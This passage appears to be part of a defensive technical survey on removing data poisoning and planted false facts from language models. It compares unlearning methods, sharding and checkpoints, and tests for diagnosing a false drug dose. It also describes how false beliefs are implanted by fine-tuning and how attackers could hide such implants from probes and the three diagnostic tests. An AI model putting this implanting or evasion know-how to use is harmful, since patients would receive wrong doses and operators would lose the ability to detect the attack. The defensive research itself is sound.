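### Potion

In *Potion*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) changed Selective Synaptic Dampening to reduce the damage to clean accuracy, which they suspected came mostly from errors in estimating importance. The original method shrinks a weight when the ratio of its importance for the data to be forgotten to its importance for the whole training set is high. If the method wrongly estimates the second value as almost zero, the ratio becomes huge and the method shrinks a weight that the model needs. *Potion* measures importance by how strongly each weight affects the size of the model's output, in a form that produces fewer values close to zero.

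Potion also chooses $\alpha$ automatically. It starts with a threshold so high that almost no weights change, then lowers it in steps. After each step it checks how often the model still gives the attacker's label to images in the deletion set, and it stops when this rate falls below a fifth of its original value. Pushing the rate to zero would damage the model, because some of the poisoned images really do belong to class zero. The search doesn't use accuracy on the remaining training data, because that accuracy falls when the repair works, since the undiscovered poisoned images still carry the wrong labels.

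The table gives average results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 100, 500 or 1,000 poisoned images. "Healed" is the share of test images with the white patch that the model classifies correctly, relative to a model retrained without poison.

| Repair | Healed, 10–100% of poison found | Change in clean accuracy (points) | Healed, one poisoned image found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potion | 93.7% | −1.4 | 68.0% |
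| Selective Synaptic Dampening | 83.4% | −5.7 | 18.2% |
| Retraining without the deletion set | 40.7% | 0.0 | 19.5% |
| None | 18.2% | 0.0 | 18.2% |

Even when only one poisoned image was known, Potion removed most of the poison's effect, though results varied widely between runs. On CIFAR-10, it took about 11 seconds, while retraining took 141. Most of Potion's time went into measuring importance over the whole training set, which would take far more computation for a language model trained on trillions of tokens.

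### Corruption without a common pattern

Potion works well on triggers because every poisoned image shares the same patch. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) showed that Potion fails badly when the corrupted examples have little in common, such as images with random wrong labels. Potion relies on the poison occupying a small group of weights, and unrelated errors are unlikely to be concentrated in the same weights.

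This property, called regularity, also explains why retraining fails so suddenly against triggers. When a corruption is regular, a few remaining examples are enough for the model to learn the whole pattern and apply it to new cases. An undiscovered image with a random wrong label does harm too, but the harm doesn't spread to other images.

Their own method lets the model relearn the poison from the remaining data but is designed to control where the model stores it. It adds new neurons to the network and removes the corruption from the original part using only the deletion set. Later training on the remaining data steers the undiscovered corruption into the new neurons, which the developer then switches off. They tested it on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, with two kinds of network and with 10% to 100% of the corrupted data known. It was the only method that matched or beat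 the others for every type of corruption and at every percentage tested.

If an attacker plants 250 articles that all give drug A's maximum dose as 400 mg, the corruption is regular, so retraining on the remaining articles could bring the false dose back. The regularity would also suit a method like Potion, if its result on images carried over to text. If the attacker instead planted one false claim about each of 250 drugs, the corruption would be irregular, and finding ten of the articles would reveal little about the other 240. However, a single article is also less likely to change a large model's answers.

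### When the developer knows all the poison

Unlearning can fail even when every poisoned example has been found. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, gave eight unlearning methods every poisoned example and up to 10% of the computing used in the original training. They ran the tests with ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, and with GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters, on film reviews. None of the methods removed all the attacks.

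One attack aimed to lower the classifier's overall accuracy. The table shows accuracy on clean test images after each repair made ten passes over the data. Retraining without the poisoned images gave 89.2%.

| Repair | 750 poisoned images | 1,250 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| More training on the clean data | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| Scrub | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| More training of the last layers only | 71.2% | 63.8% |
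| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 49.9% | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent on the poisoned images | 10% | 10% |

Gradient ascent reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance across ten classes. Further training on clean data came within three points of retraining. Scrub also recovered much of the lost accuracy, although Pawelczyk and colleagues count it as a failure on this attack.

Further training on clean data did much worse against targeted attacks, which are closer to a planted dose. In GPT-2, the team poisoned reviews that contained a chosen word, such as "Disney", so that the model gave the attacker's answer whenever the word appeared. Further training usually left such attacks in place while keeping the model's general accuracy high, so an ordinary benchmark would not reveal the problem. Gradient ascent worked well against the targeted attack on the image classifier but not against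 the one on GPT-2. Adding noise to the training updates generally worked better with more steps, but it lowered the language model's accuracy by about 10%.

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for why unlearning may not undo poisoning. Poisoned examples move the weights further than the same number of ordinary examples, so a repair with a tenth of the original training compute may not fully reverse the change. They also move the weights in directions that clean examples hardly affect, so training on clean examples can't undo that movement. The team tested both explanations on simple linear and logistic models, where they could compute the ideal repair exactly. If the second explanation holds for large models, a repair has to use the poisoned examples themselves.

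Selective Synaptic Dampening was among the eight methods, but these results don't contradict its success against the white patch, because the attacks differ. *MUBox* (2025) also assumed that the developer had identified all the poison, and found that success depended heavily on the type of attack and its setting. In its tests with flipped labels, one method failed to preserve the model's accuracy when the number of poisoned images rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

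### Results on language models

Tests on larger language models have mostly used fine-tuning data. *RapidUn* (Zhao, Lin and Zhao, 2025) poisoned about 10% of the examples used to fine-tune Llama 3 8B. Each poisoned example contained a trigger phrase and a fluent but absurd reply, such as a claim that people can obtain Bitcoin only by telepathy.

One unlearning method assumes that the original training data is no longer available, but that the developer has a small deletion set and a set of clean examples about three times as large. The method estimates how strongly each example affects the model's behaviour on the others and uses these estimates to weight the examples. It then runs training backwards on the poisoned examples and forwards on the clean ones, changing only small added matrices (LoRA). The attack succeeded less often after this repair than after three rival methods, including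 with related triggers that were not in the deletion set. On the larger of two datasets, the repair was 77 times as fast as repeating the LoRA fine-tuning on clean data.

After an attack, people can read all of a small clean set, so repairing the model with it is less likely to teach the model undiscovered poison. But 10% is more than 60,000 times the share of poisoned tokens in the largest models that Souly and colleagues trained, so the experiment provides little evidence about a few hundred documents hidden in pre-training data. As with LoRA repairs of a weight edit, the added matrices could counteract a false dose in the base model but not remove it.

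Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, dispense with the deletion set altogether. Their method, RELOAD, saves the gradient of the loss over all the training data at the end of training. To forget some of the data later, the developer computes the gradient over the data to keep and subtracts it:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(D_{\text{forget}})=\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(D)-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(D_{\text{keep}})$$

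RELOAD takes one gradient ascent step, resets the weights most closely tied to the forgotten data, and trains the model again on the data to keep.

The method suits a company that has already erased a customer's records. It doesn't find unknown poison, because the company must know which data to keep. An undiscovered poisoned document is in both $D$ and $D_{\text{keep}}$, so its contribution cancels in the subtraction. RELOAD still restored accuracy on CIFAR-10 when only 10 of 100 poisoned images had been identified, probably because those 10 shared a pattern with the rest.

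On Llama 2 7B, RELOAD made the model forget 1% of a set of invented authors in under eight minutes, changing less than 7% of the weights. At 5% and 10%, it still made the model forget the authors but could not restore the model's usefulness. Newatia and colleagues attribute this to having enough computing power to use only a small number of examples. The test involved no poisoned facts, so it doesn't show whether RELOAD could bring back a true fact that a false one had displaced.

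For drug A, restoring the correct dose is harder than removing the wrong one. Schoepf and colleagues cite work on language models by Rezaei and others, which found that methods designed to erase knowledge may fail to restore what a model knew before the corruption. A developer who gets the model to unlearn 400 mg may therefore still have to add 40 mg as a new fact.

### Facts that come back

The simplest way for a planted fact to survive unlearning is in a different wording. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) traces many failures to methods that train on only one form of a fact. Developers should use examples in several forms for unlearning, then test with other forms.

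Light fine-tuning is a stricter test. Suppose the attacker planted false doses for ten drugs and the developer unlearned all ten. A tester briefly trains a copy of the repaired model on five of the false doses, then asks about the other five. The tester's training text doesn't contain those five answers, so if the model gives them, they must have still been in the weights. In published tests of this kind, facts from a model's original training came back. Random name and birthday pairs learned by fine-tuning did not, which gives some hope for unlearning poison that was also introduced by fine-tuning.

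If the attacker planted only drug A's dose, the tester has no other false doses to train on. The tester can instead fine-tune a copy of the model on ordinary medical text and ask it for the dose at several points during training. This test is weaker, but it matches what customers are likely to do with the model.

Storing the weights at lower precision (quantisation) can also undo a repair, as Yoon and colleagues note. Unlearning methods are designed to disturb the rest of the model as little as possible, so they often change each weight only slightly. If a weight was 0.43 in the poisoned model and unlearning moved it to 0.41, rounding to one decimal place gives 0.4 in both cases. If this happens to most of the weights that matter, the rounded model behaves like the poisoned one. An operator who serves a compressed version should therefore run every test on that version too.

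The usual check for leftover training data, which measures whether the model still has an unusually low loss on the deleted examples, may miss all this. Most of the eight methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested did well on it. The team then tried a more sensitive check. They had added random noise to 1.5% of the training examples and kept a record of it, and after unlearning they measured whether the model's gradients still lined up with that noise. By this measure, none of the methods had fully removed the examples.

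Distilling the repaired model could remove false information that remains in its weights but no longer appears in its outputs. In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate the outputs of an existing one. The new model starts from random weights, so it has no source for the false dose if the repaired model never gives it. Unlike retraining, distillation doesn't require the developer to find the poisoned documents, as long as the text used for imitation is clean. But if the repaired model still gives 400 mg in response to some wordings, the new model may learn to do the same. Training a new model of similar size can also take a large part of the compute needed for a full training run.

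### Resuming from a checkpoint

A developer who saved copies of the model during training can return to one saved before the model read any poisoned documents, delete those documents and continue training. That copy is clean, so the repair is as good as full retraining. This requires a record of the order in which the model read the documents.

Developers usually shuffle their data, which removes most of the benefit of restarting from a checkpoint saved before the model read any poisoned documents. If 250 poisoned documents sit at random places in the training order, the model reads the first one, on average, after 1/251 of the run, or 0.4%. In a 57-day run, the last clean checkpoint would date from the first few hours, and the developer would have to repeat nearly all of the training.

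If all the poison came in a supplier's batch used in the last fifth of training, the developer would repeat only that fifth. For a run like DeepSeek's, that would take about 11 days and $1.1 million instead of 57 days and $5.6 million. Leaving out the whole batch would also remove any undiscovered poison, and the developer would not have to identify which documents were poisoned.

A partly traced attack is riskier. Suppose the developer has found 25 of the 250 scattered documents and resumes training from just before the earliest one found. That point is likely to come about 4% of the way through the run. By then the model has already read about nine of the undiscovered documents, and it will read the other 216 or so again when training resumes.

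### Training in shards

SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training is set up in advance so that deleting data later requires less retraining. Newatia and colleagues class it with the exact methods, which guarantee that the deleted data has no influence on the repaired model. The developer splits the data into shards and trains a separate model on each one. The system then combines the models' answers, for example by a vote. If a poisoned document turns up, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. Each shard is also divided into slices, with a checkpoint saved after each slice, so retraining can resume from the last checkpoint saved before the document was used.

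Suppose the developer uses 20 shards and the attacker's 250 documents are spread over them at random. The chance that a given shard contains none of them is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{20}\right)^{250}\approx 0.000003$$

A typical shard holds 12 or 13 poisoned documents, and the chance that even one of the 20 shards is clean is about 1 in 18,500, so the developer almost certainly has to retrain all 20 models. Dividing the shards into slices saves little retraining, because the first poisoned document in each shard comes, on average, about 7% of the way through.

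Using more shards slowly reduces the share affected by a deletion. With 1,000 shards, 250 scattered documents would still affect about 22% of them, and each model would be trained on only a thousandth of the data. Goel and colleagues note that exact methods quickly lose efficiency as the number of examples to delete grows.

If all 250 documents came from one website and the developer had put each website's pages in a single shard, only one model would need retraining. Retraining it would take 5% of the computing, which would cost about $280,000 for a run the size of DeepSeek's. The developer could also remove the whole website from the shard without tracing each document, and could switch that model off the same day and answer with the other 19 while the replacement trains.

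Sharding may also weaken the attack itself. If the poison is scattered across the shards, each model trains on only 12 or 13 poisoned documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. If it is all in one shard, the poisoned model has only one of 20 votes. But sharding also spreads out the accurate documents about an obscure drug. If only 40 pages in the dataset give drug A's dose, each model trains on about two of them, and many models may not learn the dose.

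Twenty general language models, each trained on a twentieth of the text, would probably contain less knowledge between them than one model trained on all of it, and all 20 would have to process every question. Sharding looks more practical for fine-tuning, because each shard's model can start from the same base model. Even then, the developer has to group the documents by source before training. An attacker can spread 250 pages over many websites, but that takes more work than putting them on one.

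## How do the three routes compare when they carry the same false fact?

A user who reads "400 mg" can't tell whether the figure came from a poisoned passage, an edited matrix or a batch of training documents. The operator can usually narrow down the source within an hour or two by asking the same question under three conditions. The routes differ mainly in how long the repair takes. If nobody recognises the problem for nine days, a poisoned index or an edit to a model with a clean backup leads to about 500 wrong answers. Poisoned pre-training data leads to about 3,600 if the developer retrains the model and doesn't filter its answers in the meantime.

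### Three tests after the first complaint

Before testing anything, the operator saves the logs, the index and the weights, because repairs destroy evidence. A pharmacist confirms that the right dose is 40 mg. The operator then runs three tests:

1. Ask the question with retrieval off, so that the model has only its weights to draw on.
2. Turn retrieval back on, take the passages that a tracing tool flagged out of the index, and ask again.
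3. Ask an earlier copy of the model with retrieval off. This can be a saved checkpoint, the previous release or the base model that the company fine-tuned.

Like the replays after an index repair, each test needs repeating, perhaps 20 times, in new conversations that bypass cached answers.

| Retrieval off | Flagged passages removed | Earlier copy | Most likely source of "400 mg" |
|---|---|---|---|
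| 40 mg | 40 mg | 40 mg | The flagged passages |
| 40 mg | 400 mg | 40 mg | Other text in the prompt, such as a missed passage or the system prompt |
| 400 mg | 400 mg | 40 mg | A weight edit or fine-tuning after the copy was saved |
| 400 mg | 400 mg | 400 mg | Training before the copy was saved, through an attack or an honest error |
| 400 mg | 40 mg | 40 mg | Altered weights and poisoned passages together |
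| No dose, or varying doses | No dose, or varying doses | No dose, or varying doses | The flagged passages, in a model that never knew the dose |

If only the current model gives 400 mg with retrieval off, comparing its weights with the earlier copy's helps to distinguish an edit from fine-tuning. ROME changes one matrix, while full fine-tuning changes nearly all of them. A rank-one update, which is one column multiplied by one row, also suggests an edit, but fine-tuning can produce the same pattern. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted false facts with rank-one LoRA, which adds such an update to each matrix it changes, though this took ten passes over the data instead of one. The number of changed matrices is therefore a better guide than the pattern of the update, since LoRA usually changes matrices in many layers.

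### Where the tests mislead

If an error persists after the poisoned passages are removed, Zhang and colleagues treat it as one that no attack caused. This is safe only if the model's weights are sound. If the attacker edited the weights, the error also persists, and the operator would record an attack as an ordinary mistake.

If an attacker both plants passages and edits the model, the passages can look harmless, because the model still gives 400 mg after they are removed. The operator can detect each attack by testing the index and the weights separately. If the earlier copy of the model gives 400 mg with the current index, the index is poisoned. If the current model gives 400 mg with retrieval off, the weights are wrong.

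A subtler combination would pass all three tests. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on synthetic documents about thousands of false facts. Before each document, they put the fact it supported in a special tag in the system prompt. The model learned to accept facts placed in the tag, including ones that were not in its training data. On simple questions about new facts, the original model acted on the false fact without naming the prompt as its source 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

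Sutradhar and Roger wanted to test how models behave under false beliefs, but an attacker could try similar training to make a model trust poisoned passages. With retrieval off, such a model would still answer 40 mg, so investigators using the tests would suspect only the index and leave the altered weights in use. Giving both copies of the model the same poisoned prompt could reveal the difference. This is an extrapolation, because their experiments put the facts in the system prompt, not in retrieved passages.

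When the original model followed a false fact in the tag, it usually named the prompt as the source. In one test, 30% of its responses followed the fact, but only 8% of all responses did so without citing the prompt. The operator can therefore make a quick check of the logged answer, and the model's reasoning if it was logged, for phrases such as "the provided facts state". The absence of such phrases proves little, because an operator may have told the model not to mention its sources.

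If the model never learned drug A's dose, it may guess or decline to answer with retrieval off. Slocum and colleagues asked a model about events after the end of its training data. It declined to answer about half the time before they fine-tuned it on false accounts of the events, and about 20% of the time afterward. One "400 mg" in 20 attempts could be a guess. If the current model gives 400 mg every time and the earlier copy gives a different dose on each attempt, someone probably injected the figure.

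### Weight edits, fine-tuning and prompts in one benchmark

Few studies plant the same false facts in several ways and compare the results. *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does so with weight edits, fine-tuning and in-context edits, which place the false fact in the prompt. One in-context method, IKE, adds worked examples that show the model how to use the fact. An in-context edit resembles a successful attack on the index, except that the attacker doesn't need a retriever to select the false text.

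They trained a small classifier to tell edited facts from unedited ones in GPT2-XL. It identified ROME and MEMIT edits with high accuracy from the model's outputs and internal values, and it could detect IKE from output probabilities alone. A customer of a closed model that reveals those probabilities could therefore use it to detect false text in the prompt. The classifier has to be trained on the attacker's method because it did not generalize well to others. Their discussion of detection doesn't cover fine-tuning.

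They also measured whether the attacks damaged the model's general abilities. The table shows Llama 3 8B's accuracy before and after planting misinformation, averaged over five successive edits.

| Model | Yes/no questions | Natural Questions | Maths problems | Whether one sentence follows from another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 62.2% | 33.0% | 99.6% | 85.2% |
| After ROME | 61.1% | 31.9% | 99.6% | 83.9% |
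| After fine-tuning | 62.6% | 38.0% | 99.2% | 85.0% |
| After IKE | 62.2% | 33.0% | 99.6% | 85.2% |

No attack lowered any score by more than 1.3 points, so a developer who relied on these benchmarks would not notice the attack. The largest change was an increase in the fine-tuned model's score on Natural Questions. IKE left every score unchanged because it doesn't alter the weights.

In the same study, Mao and colleagues found much more damage when they checked whether the model gave the same answers as before to questions unrelated to the planted fact. After ROME edits, Llama 3 kept only 42% of those answers, Mistral 7B 50% and Qwen2.5 7B 41%. The unrelated questions are probably closer to the edited facts than general benchmark questions are. An operator with an earlier copy of the model could ask both copies for drug A's side effects and interactions, and for the doses of similar drugs.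 Many changed answers would be a warning, even if neither copy gave an obviously false one.

The methods also differ in how far the planted fact spreads. A multi-step question requires the model to combine the planted fact with others. For example, after an edit changes which country a person comes from, the question might ask for that country's head of state. The first number in each table cell is how often the model gave the planted fact, and the second is how often it answered the multi-step question in line with that fact.

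| Model | ROME | Fine-tuning | IKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% / 21% | 57% / 37% | 56% / 30% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% / 24% | 61% / 21% | 58% / 34% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99% / 18% | 77% / 44% | 66% / 46% |

ROME planted the fact most reliably but raised the multi-step score only 2 to 5 points above the unedited model's. Fine-tuning planted it less often, but the fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models used it in multi-step questions about twice as often as the ROME-edited versions. If this applies to drug A, an edited model is more likely to give the dose as "400 mg" and then calculate the number of tablets for 40 mg, a contradiction that would help a pharmacist notice the attack. A fine-tuned model is more likely to get both answers wrong.

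Mao and colleagues planted common-sense falsehoods more successfully than specialised ones, including medical claims. An obscure drug's dose may therefore be harder to edit than a familiar fact, which weakens an assumption in the example. Ma and colleagues found that edits to widely known facts were less robust in conversation, but that finding concerns how long an edit lasts under questioning, not how easily it can be made.

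Mao and colleagues found that special prompts partly restored the original answers after in-context edits, more so in larger models, but the results were unstable. This instability hardly matters for an index, because the operator can delete the text. Mao and colleagues also describe weight edits as difficult to revert without the original model. That seems too pessimistic for ROME edits, since Youssef and colleagues reversed up to 94% of them with no information about the edits. The description is more accurate for Qwen2.5, where the same method restored 63%.

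### How deeply each method plants a fact

Slocum and colleagues studied whether a model merely repeats a planted fact or treats it like something it learned in training. They planted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, which has the same form as a false dose. They grouped the facts by plausibility:

- events after the model's training data ends, which nothing in that data contradicts
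- false versions of earlier events
- subtle technical errors
- egregious falsehoods, such as a new law of gravity

One study compared three ways of giving a model the same false fact. For prompting, it used the most effective of 20 persuasive system prompts written by a model. For weight editing, it used AlphaEdit. For fine-tuning, a model wrote 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, such as news articles and textbook pages, set in a world where the false fact was true. The target model was then trained on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Generating the documents cost about $80 per fact with one commercial model and about $16 with a cheaper one.

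Their tests measure three properties:

- **Generality** is whether the model uses the fact when nobody mentions it. For the cake example, they asked for the code for a smart oven, for safety rules in a commercial bakery and for an estimate of a bakery's equipment budget.
- **Robustness** is whether the fact holds up under challenge. They told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text that stated the fact, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns.
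- **Internal representation** is whether the model's activations treat the claim like a true one. They trained a simple classifier, called a truth probe, to separate true statements from false ones by their activations. They then ran it on the planted claim and on the fact it had replaced.

Fine-tuning did well on all three, except when the fact was egregiously false. Prompted models used the false fact in related tasks but often gave it up when challenged. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often planting one aspect of a fact without the rest.

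Slocum and colleagues then let a fine-tuned reasoning model reason at greater length, up to about 1,200 tokens, and told it to look for contradictions. This did not consistently weaken the planted facts. The model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Planted facts also carried over into Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although every training document was in English.

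The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which replaces one object in a short statement. Slocum and colleagues wanted to plant detailed stories, so they had to break each one into many edits. A maximum dose is a single short fact and suits AlphaEdit better. The edited model would probably answer "400 mg" to a direct question, but the results give little reason to expect that figure to appear in a dosing calculator it writes.

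Prompting can get closer to fine-tuning if the attacker first trains the model to accept tagged facts. Sutradhar and Roger trained a model this way, and it matched models fine-tuned on the individual facts in some reasoning tests, but it was more likely to give in when a user pushed back.

### Are deeply planted facts harder to detect?

Tests that rely on contradictions will probably miss facts planted by fine-tuning. In conversations studied by Ma and colleagues, edited models often returned to the original answer after a few related questions. Slocum and colleagues' fine-tuned models mostly kept the planted answer through the four-turn debate, and some tried to persuade the other model. For drug A, such a model might give the dose as 400 mg and the daily count as 20 tablets of 20 mg, and confidently justify both.

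Checking the activations is also unreliable for plausible claims. Slocum and colleagues trained a stricter probe to find any signal that separates planted falsehoods from true statements. They planted 20 false and 20 true facts in an 8-billion-parameter model and tested the probe on each fact after training it on the others. It identified most of the falsehoods, but it missed all of the fine-tuned facts about events after the training data ends and three of the five about earlier events. A false dose for an obscure drug is also plausible in this sense, because little in the model's other knowledge contradicts it.

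Planting a fact this deeply requires more visible preparation. A planted fact usually began to take hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, compared with the 250 that planted a trigger in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the first comes from fine-tuning on a false claim and the second from training a model from scratch to react to a trigger phrase. But thousands of documents that all name drug A would be easy to find by keyword search. For plausible facts, an attacker could use fewer documents and repeat them many times, but the duplicates could then be found.

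The fine-tuned models were also detectable from their answers, which tended to mention the planted subject when the question was only distantly related to it. Asking whether they had any surprising beliefs often brought out the planted fact, because the synthetic documents used words for surprise much more often than ordinary web text. An operator could easily ask a suspect model this question, but an attacker who knew about it could remove such words from the documents.

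Slocum and colleagues reduced these signs by adding ordinary web text and starting each document with a marker that the model did not learn to produce. This hardly weakened the planted facts. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, using fewer documents also weakened the traces but lowered a score for how far the model had accepted the false fact. Slocum and colleagues found that adding unrelated text could preserve acceptance but required much more computing.

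Shallow facts can be hard to find. AlphaEdit did worst in Slocum and colleagues' tests, but its edits were the hardest to read from the weights, and EditScope recovered at most 3% of the planted objects. How easily an operator detects a planted fact seems to depend as much on the attack method and the detection tool as on the fact's depth.

Fine-tuning on a single false fact can also cause damage that common benchmarks miss. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether things such as Hogwarts and an invented river were real or fictional. Models fine-tuned on one false fact lost much of their ability to tell the difference, but their scores on three general benchmarks were within the margin of error of the original model's. An operator could ask both copies of a suspect model such questions, although legitimate fine-tuning might have a similar effect.

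### Are they harder to remove?

The evidence doesn't settle how the three routes compare. Slocum and colleagues measured how well facts can be implanted, but a fact's resistance to argument is a poor guide to whether it will survive a change in the weights. A fact that holds up through a four-turn debate might still disappear when a developer dampens a few weights.

Indirect evidence suggests that weight edits are easier to undo than facts learned from many documents. In GPT2-XL, removing one component of a ROME-edited matrix restored most of the original answers. Fine-tuning on thousands of varied documents leaves no single large component to remove. But if the attacker planted the fact with LoRA and kept the added matrices in a separate file, the operator can undo the change exactly by not loading that file. So the ease of removing a false fact may depend more on the attacker's choice of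 tool than on how deeply the model learned it.

Slocum and colleagues trained a model on synthetic documents that each opened with a warning that the contents were false. The warning weakened the planting of egregious false facts but had little effect on plausible ones. Conversational training examples that told the model to pretend the facts were true prevented the planting altogether. A developer who archives the poisoned articles about drug A under a warning label should therefore keep the archive out of the next training run.

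None of these studies planted the same dose of a false fact in copies of one model by editing and by fine-tuning, measured its depth in each copy, and then applied the same repairs. If the copies where the fact was deeper recovered less often after equal effort, that would show that depth makes removal harder.

### The four stages for drug A

The table applies the exposure formula to five versions of the attack, assuming 50 relevant questions a day. Each stage that depends on people takes at least a day, and computing that takes less than an hour counts as zero.

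| Stage (days) | Poisoned index | Weight edit, clean copy kept | Weight edit, no clean copy | Poisoned fine-tuning data | Poisoned pre-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Locate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Remove | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 57 |
| Verify | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 10 | 12 | 13 | 72 |
| Wrong answers | 550 | 500 | 600 | 650 | 3,600 |

Only some of these figures were measured. Tracing a passage took about two seconds, and a deletion takes effect as soon as the database marks the passage. Comparing hashes and copying back one matrix takes minutes. The 57-day figure is the length of DeepSeek's final training run for V3.

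The other figures are assumptions. The nine days come from the original example. The day for locating covers the three tests and a pharmacist's review. Reading the training documents takes staff longer. Verifying the index takes a day because the operator has to see whether the next nightly import brings the passage back. Restored weights need no such wait, because a matching hash proves the file is the original. Repeating a fine-tuning run may take more or less than a day, depending on the model and the data.

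The column without a clean copy also assumes that the reversal works. In Qwen2.5, the original answer did not return in 37% of cases. If each failure adds two more days, the average rises by 0.37 × 2 × 50 = 37 wrong answers.

### Which assumptions change the ranking

The order of the first two columns depends on detection taking equally long for both. The index is one day slower than the edit with a clean copy, so the two tie if someone notices the poisoned passage a day sooner than the edit. That could happen if the system shows its sources, since a pharmacist who follows the link may recognise a bad page. If someone notices the passage two days sooner, the index leads to 450 wrong answers and the edit to 500.

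A nightly hash check shifts the order the other way because it reveals the weight edit within a day, whichever fact the attacker chose. This cuts the total to two days and 100 wrong answers. Running a list of verified questions every night shortens detection on every route, but only if the list includes drug A. In that case the order stays the same, with 150 wrong answers for the index and 3,200 for pre-training data.

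Without a clean copy, the weight edit drops from first place to second, behind the index. The availability of a clean copy is the easiest assumption for an operator to control, because it only takes storage and a hash kept out of the attacker's reach.

The last column depends on the decision to retrain. A developer could instead use Slocum and colleagues' method to fine-tune the model on synthetic documents that give the correct dose. If the tests take a day, writing the documents and training the model take two, and verification takes one, the total is 13 days and 650 wrong answers, the same as for poisoned fine-tuning data. But none of these studies tested the method as a repair. It would correct only the facts the developer knows are wrong, and the poisoned documents would still have shaped the rest of the model.

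A filter narrows the gaps between the routes without changing their order. If the operator starts blocking dose answers about drug A on the day the problem is recognised, and the filter catches 90% of them, about five wrong answers a day still get through. The total is then 460 wrong answers for the index, 455 for the edit with a clean copy and 765 for pre-training data. In each case, 450 of these come from the nine days before anyone acted, and the rest get past the filter during the repair.

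### Official guidance and dated incidents

NIST's recovery outcomes cover computer systems in general, but an operator can apply them to each route by deciding what counts as the backup. The backup is a snapshot for the index, the saved weights for an edited model, and the dataset together with any checkpoints for a trained model. NIST leaves the criteria for declaring recovery complete to the organisation, which therefore has to decide in advance what standard the repair of the drug A fact must meet.

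None of these studies documents a real incident with dates for the planting, discovery and repair. The researchers planted the false facts themselves, so their experiments can measure how long the search and repair take, but not how long a victim would take to notice. The studies therefore have no measurement to compare with the nine days, although that period accounts for most of the wrong answers on every route except pre-training.

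Operators could supply these dates after an attack if they keep the right records. The database's upload time is the planting date of a poisoned passage. For a weight edit, the first nightly hash that fails to match narrows the date to one day. For training data, the arrival date of a supplier's batch is the earliest day the documents could have entered the pipeline, and the model's release date is when users began to receive the false dose. The other two dates are those of the first complaint and the first passed verification test.
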